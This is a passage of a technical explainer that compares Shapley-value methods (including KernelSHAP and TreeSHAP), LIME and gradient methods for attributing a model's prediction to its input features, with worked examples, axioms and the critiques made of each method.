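# How Shapley-value methods, LIME and gradient methods measure a feature's contribution to a prediction

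## What does it mean for a feature to contribute to a prediction?

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution score, for its part in the result. Dozens of these methods exist, and there are three main families. Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. LIME approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model. Gradient methods use the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. The scores from these families measure different things, because "contribution" has several meanings.

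A trained model can be treated as a function f with fixed parameters. It takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number f(x), the prediction. Each entry in the list is a feature, such as an applicant's age, the brightness of a pixel, or the presence of a word. If the model chooses among several classes, f(x) is the score of the class the user wants explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts no further condition on f, which may be a neural network or a collection of decision trees. Only gradient methods need f to be differentiable.

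Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a function to one real number per feature. This definition leaves open what the numbers mean. They also observe that researchers have not agreed on what a "correct" explanation is.

The methods compared here are post hoc, meaning that they work on a trained model without changing it. They are also local in the sense that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use in *Explaining by Removing*, which means that they explain an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis. Global methods describe the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Local and global results can easily differ. For example, age might be the most useful feature across all of a hospital's patients but play no part in the prediction for one of them. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE,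 a global method related to the Shapley methods, which divides up the model's predictive performance and therefore needs the true answers for comparison. A local score concerns only the model's output, so it applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

A lender might use such scores to tell an applicant which entries lowered a credit score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, name medicine and finance among the fields where a lack of tools for inspecting neural networks limits trust in them. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) describes a clinical model that produces its own importance scores, which the researchers checked by masking high-scoring inputs and measuring how much the prediction changed. Scientists also use such scores to audit models. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022),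 in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, examined a network that counts atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour). They concluded that it had classified one weather snapshot by the right wind patterns, although several of the methods they tried returned little but noise.

### Nudging, removing and sharing out

A feature's contribution to a prediction can mean how fast the output changes with small changes in the feature, how much removing the feature changes the output, or what share of the difference between the output and a reference output is attributed to the feature.

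The effect of a small change in one feature is measured by a slope, the change in output divided by the change in the feature, with the other features held fixed. As the change in the feature shrinks to zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives for all the features. It measures how steeply the output changes near the current input, not how far the features' current values have moved the output from some starting point.

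Ancona and colleagues show the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, and which one an investor needs depends on whether they are deciding where to put another dollar or working out where the final capital came from.

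Mamalakis and colleagues point out that a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas a contribution is measured in units of output. If the investor starts recording x₂ in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its slope rises from 10 to 10,000, but its contribution is still $10,000. Comparing the slopes of an applicant's age and income therefore means little until someone has decided how many dollars of income count as much as one year of age.

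The gradient is still the right tool for small enough changes to a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that it always succeeds at inferring how the model behaves under such changes, whereas SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path, may not. The gradient can mislead when a user reads it as the amount a feature contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so using it as the score would give the feature no credit, even though the feature alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

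Removing the feature reveals its contribution in this case, since the output falls from 1 to 0 when x goes from 2 back to 0. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has a factor with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. They count 26 explanation methods that use some version of this idea, including SHAP and LIME. But most models need a value for every feature, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes. In practice, removing a feature therefore means replacing its value with another one, which somebody has to choose.

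The simplest choice is to take it from a reference input, a fixed input r = (r₁, …, r_d) that stands for "nothing here" or "nothing unusual here". Many papers call it the baseline. It may be a black image, a list of zeros or the average applicant. Occlusion is the most direct removal method that uses one. It replaces a single feature with its reference value, leaves the rest of the input intact, and takes the drop in output as the score:

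occlusion score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

The name "occlusion" comes from image classification, where researchers slid a grey patch across a picture and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed.

The reference input also makes the third meaning possible. Run the model on the reference and it returns f(r). The difference f(x) − f(r) is a gap that the features must between them account for, since nothing else distinguishes the two inputs. An attribution method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to exactly this gap:

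φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(r)

where φᵢ is the score of feature i. The literature also calls the property efficiency or local accuracy. It lets a user read the scores like the lines of a bill. On its own it is a weak demand, because a method that handed the entire gap to one arbitrary feature would satisfy it as well. Every complete method needs some further rule for the division.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026) write in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that importance has meaning only relative to what counts as missing. Changing this reference changes the total to be divided among the features. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, demonstrate the effect on simulated data in which one feature adds its own value to the outcome and averages 2. That feature contributes 2 on average when measured against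 zero, but nothing on average when measured against its own mean. They conclude that a method measures different things with the two references, and that a feature with a large score under one reference can be irrelevant under another.

This comparison is easy to make without noticing. Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate slopes and contributions with f = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0,0), where the output is 1. The slopes are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but they credit the whole output to x₂ because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1. That is sound if they are comparing the output with zero. But if the reference input is (0,0), it is the same as the input being explained, so the outputs don't differ and neither feature gets any credit.

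Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and effects measured against a baseline "global" attributions, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms. Both kinds concern a single prediction, so "global" here does not refer to a whole dataset.

### A running example

In a linear model such as the investor's, removal and sharing give the same numbers: taking away the first investment costs $105,000, and $105,000 is also its share of the total. A function with three features is enough to pull them apart:

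f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃

The input to explain is (1,1,1), where f = 2 + 1 = 3. The reference input is (0,0,0), where f = 0. The gap is therefore 3. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero:

| Feature removed | Input after removal | Output | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0,1,1) | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| x₂ | (1,0,1) | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| x₃ | (1,1,0) | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The scores are (2,1,1). They add up to 4, although the output rose by only 3 from the reference.

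The extra 1 comes from the term x₂²x₃, which is a product: setting either feature to zero wipes out all of it. Occlusion charges the full loss to x₂ when x₂ goes and charges the same loss again to x₃ when x₃ goes. A part of the output that depends on features jointly in this way, and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce, is an interaction. For two features one can measure it by taking the output with both present, subtracting the output with each present alone, and adding back the output with neither. Leaving x₁ at zero throughout, the calculation for x₂ and x₃ is

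f(0,1,1) − f(0,1,0) − f(0,0,1) + f(0,0,0) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

So the pair has an interaction of 1, and neither feature has any effect by itself. By contrast, x₁ has an effect of 2 whatever the values of the other two features.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) split the difference between a model's output and its value at the reference into the independent effect of each feature and the interaction effect of each group of features. They prove that a feature's occlusion score is its independent effect plus the whole of every interaction it takes part in, so occlusion counts an interaction among k features k times. In their example, a model scores a scene as a study room by 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, with each object either present (1) or absent (0). When all three objects are present, the output is 5. Occlusion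 gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, a total of 9, because it counts the interaction worth 2 three times.

Each occlusion score correctly measures how much the prediction changes when that feature alone is removed, but adding the scores can give the wrong effect for removing several features together. In the running example, removing x₂ lowers the prediction by 1, removing x₃ lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. No rule that gives each feature a single score can fix this, because the two scores would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the scores from occlusion and four gradient-based methods add up correctly for every set of removed features only if the model behaves linearly.

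The same thing happens with photographs. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares. A small patch of an animal may matter little while the rest of the animal is still visible.

A complete method has to bring the total in the running example down to 3. Of that, 2 clearly comes from x₁, and the remaining 1 comes from the interaction between x₂ and x₃. Completeness doesn't determine whether to split that 1 evenly or give x₂ more because the formula squares it.

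Shapley-value methods divide the gap between the prediction and a reference output among the features, by averaging the change in output when a feature joins different sets of other features. Among gradient methods, the plain gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while Integrated Gradients computes each feature's share of the gap from the slopes between the reference input and the actual input. LIME comes closest to measuring the effect of removing a feature. It repeatedly alters many features at once and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, so its scores are typical effects over a neighbourhood of the input and need not add up to the gap.

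## How do Shapley-value methods compute a contribution?

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the one unit of output that x₂ and x₃ produce together in the running example. Game theorists had faced the same problem with people who earn something jointly and must divide it. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953, and Shapley-value methods apply that rule to features.

### Dividing a joint payoff

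Shapley's problem starts with a set N of n players. Any group of them is called a coalition, and the value function v gives the payoff v(S) that each coalition S could obtain without the other players, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the goal as dividing v(N), the payoff of all the players together, in a fair and unique way that takes into account what every smaller coalition could have obtained.

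*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives an example with three players and $300. A coalition gets the money if it includes player 1 and at least one other player, and otherwise gets nothing. Players 2 and 3 can therefore replace each other, but neither can replace player 1. If each player received the amount the full group would lose without them, player 1 would receive all $300, despite being unable to get any money alone.

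Under Shapley's rule, the players arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff of those already there. This amount, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is player i's marginal contribution to the coalition S. It depends on who came earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order of arrival. The $300 game has six orders. Player 1 adds $300 in the four orders where somebody else comes first, and so receives 4/6 of $300, or $200. Player 2 adds $300 only in the one order where they arrive second, after player 1, and so receives 1/6 of $300, or $50. Player 3 also receives $50.

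Write φᵢ for player i's payoff, and Pᵢ(π) for the set of players who come before i in the order π. Then

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_π [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The other common formula has one term for each coalition S that does not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The two formulas agree because a marginal contribution depends on which players came before i, but not on the order in which they came. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The same marginal contribution therefore appears |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! times in the first formula, and collecting the equal terms gives the second. The weight on each term is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i.

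With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player and 1/3 for the coalition of both. Player 2 in the $300 game has a nonzero marginal contribution only to the coalition {1}, so its Shapley value is 1/6 of $300, or $50, as before.

### Four conditions that leave one rule

The case for averaging over arrivals is that it is provably the only rule that meets four conditions at once. Efficiency, the older name for completeness, requires the payoffs to sum to v(N). Symmetry requires equal payoffs for two players who would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player condition gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's payoff in it is the same weighted sum of their payoffs in those two. Many authors require only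 additivity, which covers plain sums and is enough for the proof.

Narahari explains the reason for linearity with a cricket match in which the toss decides which of two games the team will play. A player's expected payoff before the toss should equal the average of the payoffs after each outcome. In *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, Roth describes Shapley's proposal as a way to put a number on the value of playing a game, and linearity fits that original purpose.

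The proof uses unanimity games. For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns 1 to any coalition that includes every member of T, and 0 to all others. Players outside T add nothing, so the null player condition gives them 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and by efficiency each gets 1/|T|. If the game assigns c instead of 1, each member gets c/|T| by the same argument.

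Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way:

v = Σ_T c_T · u_T

One can find the coefficients by starting with the smallest coalitions. A single player's coefficient is what that player obtains alone. For a larger coalition, c_T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller coalitions inside T. Additivity then fixes the payoff in the whole game:

φᵢ = Σ_{T containing i} c_T / |T|

The conditions therefore allow at most one rule, and the average over arrival orders meets all four. Efficiency, for example, holds because the marginal contributions in any single order add up to v(N).

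In the $300 game, the coalitions {1,2} and {1,3} each have a coefficient of 300. The full group has 300 − 300 − 300 = −300, which corrects for counting the money twice. For a pair, the coefficient is the interaction from the previous section. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the coalition's members, so player 1 gets 150 + 150 − 100 = 200 and player 2 gets 150 − 100 = 50. Occlusion instead credits each coefficient in full to every member.

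### From players to features

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that a machine-learning model is not a coalitional game by default, because its input is a list of values, not a set of players. To make it one, a user treats the features as players and chooses a value function v. The features in a coalition S keep their actual values, and the others take replacement values. If the replacements come from a single reference input r, v(S) is the model's output on the mixed input minus f(r), its output on r. Other replacements are possible, and the choice of replacement can change every feature's score.

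For the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃ with input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0), the coalitions have these values: 2 for {x₁}, {x₁,x₂} and {x₁,x₃}; 0 for {x₂} and {x₃}; 1 for {x₂,x₃}; and 3 for all three features. The six orders of arrival give these marginal contributions:

| Order of arrival | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
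| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores are (2, 1/2, 1/2), which sum to 3. The method credits the whole interaction to whichever of x₂ and x₃ it adds later, and it adds each one later in half of the orders. The square on x₂ has no effect, because the calculation uses only the values 0 and 1, which are their own squares.

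Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to single predictions. They wanted to fix methods that change one feature at a time. Such methods fail on the expression "1 OR 1", where both inputs score zero because changing either one alone leaves the result at 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead compare average outputs, treating all values of an unknown input as equally likely. The average is 3/4 when neither input is known and 1 when one or both are known. Each input therefore has a separate effect of 1/4, and the pair has an interaction of −1/4. Each input gets half of the interaction, so its contribution is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

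They started from interactions between features rather than from orders of arrival. They divided each interaction equally among its features, reasoning that it would not exist without each of them, and then proved that the result is the Shapley value. An earlier version of their method retrained the model on each subset of features. The later version averaged over replacement values instead, so it could explain a single trained model without retraining it.

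The name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all explain a prediction with a formula of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked which scores φᵢ have three properties. Local accuracy is completeness. Missingness gives a score of zero to a feature that is absent from the input being explained. Consistency compares two models: if a feature's marginal contributions in one are all at least as large as in the other, its score there must not be smaller. Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three, so that any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

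The theorem also needs symmetry, which they treat as redundant. A method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and records their marginal contributions has all three properties but not symmetry, and it would score the running example (2, 0, 1). Even with symmetry, the theorem singles out one set of scores only after a value function has been chosen.

### Computing the values when there are too many coalitions

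Three features form 8 coalitions, and d features form 2^d, which is over a million for 20 features and about 6 × 10²³ for 79. Chen and colleagues note that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every game as the number of players grows. In practice, software either estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

The simplest way to estimate contributions is to sample random orders. For each order, the program starts from the reference input, switches the features to their actual values one by one, and records each change in output. It then averages each feature's recorded changes over m orders. Each order needs d + 1 runs of the model, and the estimates always sum to the gap because the changes within each order sum to it. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj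 and Kononenko, 2014) uses a variant that estimates one feature at a time. For each sample, the program draws a random order and a random replacement input. It then runs the model twice, once with the feature at its actual value and once with it at its replacement value, and records the difference.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the averaging with a regression. It evaluates the model on various coalitions and looks for the additive formula that best predicts the outputs. With v now standing for the raw model output, so that v(∅) = f(r), it minimises

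Σ_S w(S) · [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ]²

and the weights that make the solution equal the Shapley values are

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. The regression must therefore fit those two points exactly, which gives two constraints: φ₀ = v(∅), and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(N). The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has about 0.0014. LIME solves a regression of the same kind with different weights.

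In the running example, all six remaining coalitions have the weight 1/3, so the weights drop out. The constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 3. After substituting the second constraint into the errors for the pairs, the sum to minimise is

2(φ₁ − 2)² + φ₂² + (φ₂ − 1)² + φ₃² + (φ₃ − 1)²

The minimum is at φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = φ₃ = 1/2, which satisfies the constraint and matches the table. The formula is still off by 1/2 for each coalition that contains exactly one of x₂ and x₃, because no additive formula can reproduce an interaction.

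Using every coalition takes on the order of 2^d + d³ steps, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions when there are many features. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders did to reach similar accuracy.

Both kinds of sampling leave a random error. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that their estimate is correct on average and roughly normally distributed. With m samples, its variance is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the feature's marginal contributions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. In the running example, x₁ always contributes 2, so one order gives its exact score. The contribution of x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its standard error is 0.5/√m, or 0.05 after 100 orders. One run could easily return 0.55 for x₂ and 0.45 for x₃, and the next run the reverse, so ranking the two features on either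 result would reflect only random error.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's adaptive version uses the difference in variance to save computation. It takes a few samples for every feature, estimates each variance, and then draws each further sample for the feature where it will reduce the expected error most. Another improvement pairs each sampled coalition with its complement. Chen and colleagues compared such variants on models made of 100 decision trees. KernelSHAP with paired coalitions approached the exact values fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features, but adaptive sampling was fastest on one with 280. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the 280 features had almost no effect and so needed few samples. When they added 100 features with no effect to the smallest dataset, the adaptive methods lost the least accuracy.

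The exact values for that comparison came from TreeSHAP, a family of algorithms for decision trees and collections of them. A tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. For one explained input, one reference input and one leaf with output *w*, a mixture of the two inputs reaches the leaf only if a certain set of *a* features have their explained values and another set of *b* features have their reference values. In a random order of arrival, one of the *a* features adds *w* if it arrives after the other *a* − 1 and before all of the *b*, which has probability (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!. One of the *b* features subtracts *w* if it arrives after all of the *a* and before the other *b* − 1, which has probability *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!. Adding up each feature's average changes over the leaves gives its exact Shapley value without listing any coalitions.

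For example, suppose a tree returns 1 when x₂ and x₃ both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The only leaf with a nonzero output has a = 2 and b = 0, so x₂ and x₃ each score 1/2. A second tree that returns 2 when x₁ exceeds 0.5 gives x₁ a score of 2. By additivity, the scores for the sum of the two trees are (2, 1/2, 1/2).

According to Chen and colleagues, the version of TreeSHAP that uses reference inputs takes time proportional to the size of the model and to the number of those inputs. Another version uses no reference inputs. At a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It takes on the order of L·H² steps for a tree with L leaves and depth H. For 100 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps, regardless of how many features the data has. This version has no sampling error either,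 but it estimates a different value function, and only approximately.

### Do rules for dividing payoffs suit explanations?

The uniqueness theorem is a reason to use Shapley values only if one wants its conditions to hold. Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep, so it matters whether conditions for dividing payoffs also make sense for explaining predictions.

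Lundberg and Lee tested this on people. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only one of fever and cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Participants divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In another task, they divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group had earned $1 for each correct answer by its highest scorer. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The most common human answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Both tasks asked people to assign credit, so the result supports Shapley values as a way of sharing credit, but people also want other things from an explanation.

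In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object to the additivity axiom in particular. They see little meaning in the sum of two games, and they cite a game theory textbook in which the axiom is described as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving zero to every feature that never changes the output and dividing the total equally among the rest. That rule would score the running example (1, 1, 1).

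Kumar and colleagues concede that this alternative would be useless for a linear model because it would ignore the coefficients. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, each of the d features gets f(x)/d, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values of 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each feature gets a score of 50.

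The main reply to the objection about additivity predates the objection. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee's consistency restates for models. A player's payoff can therefore depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Additivity follows from these conditions, so it doesn't need to be assumed. Serrano, who also regards additivity as the axiom with the least ethical content, calls Young's result a "beautiful counterpart" to Shapley's.

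In the running example, feature x₁ adds 2 to every coalition, with or without the term x₂²x₃ in the model. Without that term, only x₁ would matter and it would score 2, so Young's condition requires it to score 2 in the full model as well. Symmetry splits the remaining 1 evenly between x₂ and x₃. The equal division (1, 1, 1) fails Young's condition. If the model changed to 2x₁ + 4x₂²x₃, the output would rise to 6 and the score of x₁ would double from 1 to 2, although x₁ would still add 2 to every coalition.

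A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so additivity makes a feature's score for the forest the average of its scores for the trees, a property TreeSHAP depends on.

Symmetry and efficiency alone force the equal scores in the product model. When an absent feature counts as zero on average, the product is zero until the last feature is added, so all the features have identical marginal contributions. Additivity is therefore not the cause of the equal scores, though Young's theorem does not make them any more informative. Giving 50 a higher score than 2 requires changing the value function or giving up symmetry. For example, using a reference value of 1 for both features changes the scores to 25.5 for 2 and 73.5 for 50.

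Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over orders. Each marginal contribution measures what changes when a feature is added to a particular set of other features. They doubt that the average of these changes is a sensible summary, because research on human explanation finds that people select a few contrasts and ignore the rest. Their example is a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that the temperature explains the long wings better than a mutation does, because only the temperature is necessary.

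If a beetle has both mutations, the credit is divided as in the $300 game, with the temperature as player 1. The temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the ranking agrees with Lipton's. If a beetle has only one mutation and is compared with a beetle that has neither and is at an ordinary temperature, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each. Lipton would still prefer the temperature, because another beetle could have grown long wings through the other mutation. The Shapley value can't reflect this because the other mutation is absent from both inputs being compared.

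A defender can answer the complaint that the orders are artificial by saying they are only a way of calculating. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reach the same numbers by splitting interactions equally, and KernelSHAP reaches them by regression, without supposing that features arrive in any order. But an equal split may not be what the user wants to know. Kumar and colleagues discuss an alternative by Frye, Feige and Rowat, which gives up symmetry and averages only over certain orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. The scores then depend on how much the user knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

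Other critics use a logical definition of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it appears in some rule that guarantees the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped. The paper proves that for Boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes these problems to the coalitions used in the calculation. It argues that every coalition is acceptable when players divide a payoff, but some sets of features should not count towards an explanation.

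A function of two features shows how an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. Let the output be 1 except when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and consider the input (1,1). The value x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output, so x₂ appears in no irreducible rule and is irrelevant. If all values are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Learning that x₂ = 1 while x₁ is unknown lowers the average to 1/2, and learning it after x₁ changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, −1/4 and 0, which is −1/8. The Shapley value of x₁ is 3/8. The score for x₂ is a correct average, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which feature values were enough to guarantee the prediction.

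## How does LIME compute a contribution?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits the same kind of additive formula as KernelSHAP but gives the most weight to coalitions that resemble the original input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME therefore fits a simple model, called the surrogate, near that input and uses its coefficients as attribution scores.

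### Fitting the surrogate

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can understand, which may differ from the model's numerical inputs. For example, a text classifier may take in lists of numbers that encode meanings, while the explanation refers to words. For an image, the parts are usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A mask z = (z₁, …, z_d) describes each altered version of the input, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The original input has the mask (1, …, 1).

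The program draws random masks, builds the altered input for each one, and runs the model on it. These runs take up most of the time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction from the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

Each sample then receives a weight that depends on its distance D from the original input:

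π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

This function is the kernel, and σ is its width, or bandwidth. The original input has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A smaller σ makes it fall faster.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's output on the altered input and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K nonzero coefficients, so that a reader sees only a few features. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical. They instead select K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit those features by weighted least squares. The public LIME software can also keep every feature and use ridge regression, which only shrinks the coefficients.

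In one example from the paper that introduced LIME, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's highest-scoring words for one message included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the message headers, and its accuracy alone did not show this.

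Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where the approach fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of present and absent patches can represent the reason. If the model is far from linear even near the input, no linear surrogate will describe it well. A user can detect the second problem by checking how closely the surrogate fits the samples.

### Words, patches and quartiles

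The software makes different choices for text, images and tables. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe these defaults:

| Data | A feature is present if | A feature is absent if | How the software draws a sample | Distance |
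|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | the word remains | all copies of the word are gone | picks how many words to delete, then which ones | cosine |
| Images | the superpixel is intact | its average colour fills the superpixel | keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 | cosine |
| Tables | the value is in the same quartile as the input's | the value is in another quartile | picks a quartile for each feature, then a value within it | Euclidean |

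These choices determine what counts as near the input. For an image with 100 superpixels, about 95% of samples remove between 40 and 60 of them, so LIME hardly ever tests an almost intact image. The default kernel does little to correct this, because it gives an image with half its superpixels missing a weight of about 0.5. The software computes the weight as exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν = 0.25 and D is the cosine distance, which for masks is 1 minus the square root of the share of parts present. Text samples cover a wider range, because the software is as likely to delete one word as to delete nearly all of them.

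In all three cases, the software alters features without regard to how they vary together in real data. Li and Ting (2025) reject LIME's explanations for this reason in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*.

### What a presence coefficient measures

Suppose that each feature is present or absent independently of the others and that all samples have equal weight. With enough samples, least squares then gives

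φᵢ = (average output when feature i is present) − (average output when it is absent)

Garreau and Mardaoui derive an equivalent formula for images when the kernel is very wide. A score is therefore the average effect of a feature being present, over many combinations of the other features.

The running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃ with input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0), has eight masks. The average output is 2.25 when x₁ is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so x₁ scores the difference, 2. For x₂ the averages are 1.5 and 1, so it scores 1/2, and so does x₃. The intercept φ₀ is −1/4, because the surrogate's average must match the model's average of 1.25.

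These scores equal the Shapley values, but the surrogate predicts −0.25 for the reference, where the model's output is 0, and 2.75 for the original input, where the output is 3. KernelSHAP requires its surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points, whereas LIME treats them like any other samples.

The scores still sum to the gap of 3, but only because no interaction here involves more than two features. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a model that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p superpixels and their replacement colour is dark, each scores about 1/2^(p−1). A superpixel that contains the whole shape therefore scores about 1, while five that share it score about 1/16 each, or 5/16 in total. Dividing the same image into smaller superpixels can lower the scores and their sum even though the model's output stays the same.

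The kernel's width changes the scores too. Suppose D is the Euclidean distance between masks, so that D² is the number of absent features. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that weighting all masks by this kernel is equivalent to giving them equal weight and keeping each feature independently with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

In the running example, x₂ adds 1 if x₃ is present and 0 otherwise, so its average effect is q. The scores are (2, q, q) and the intercept is −q²:

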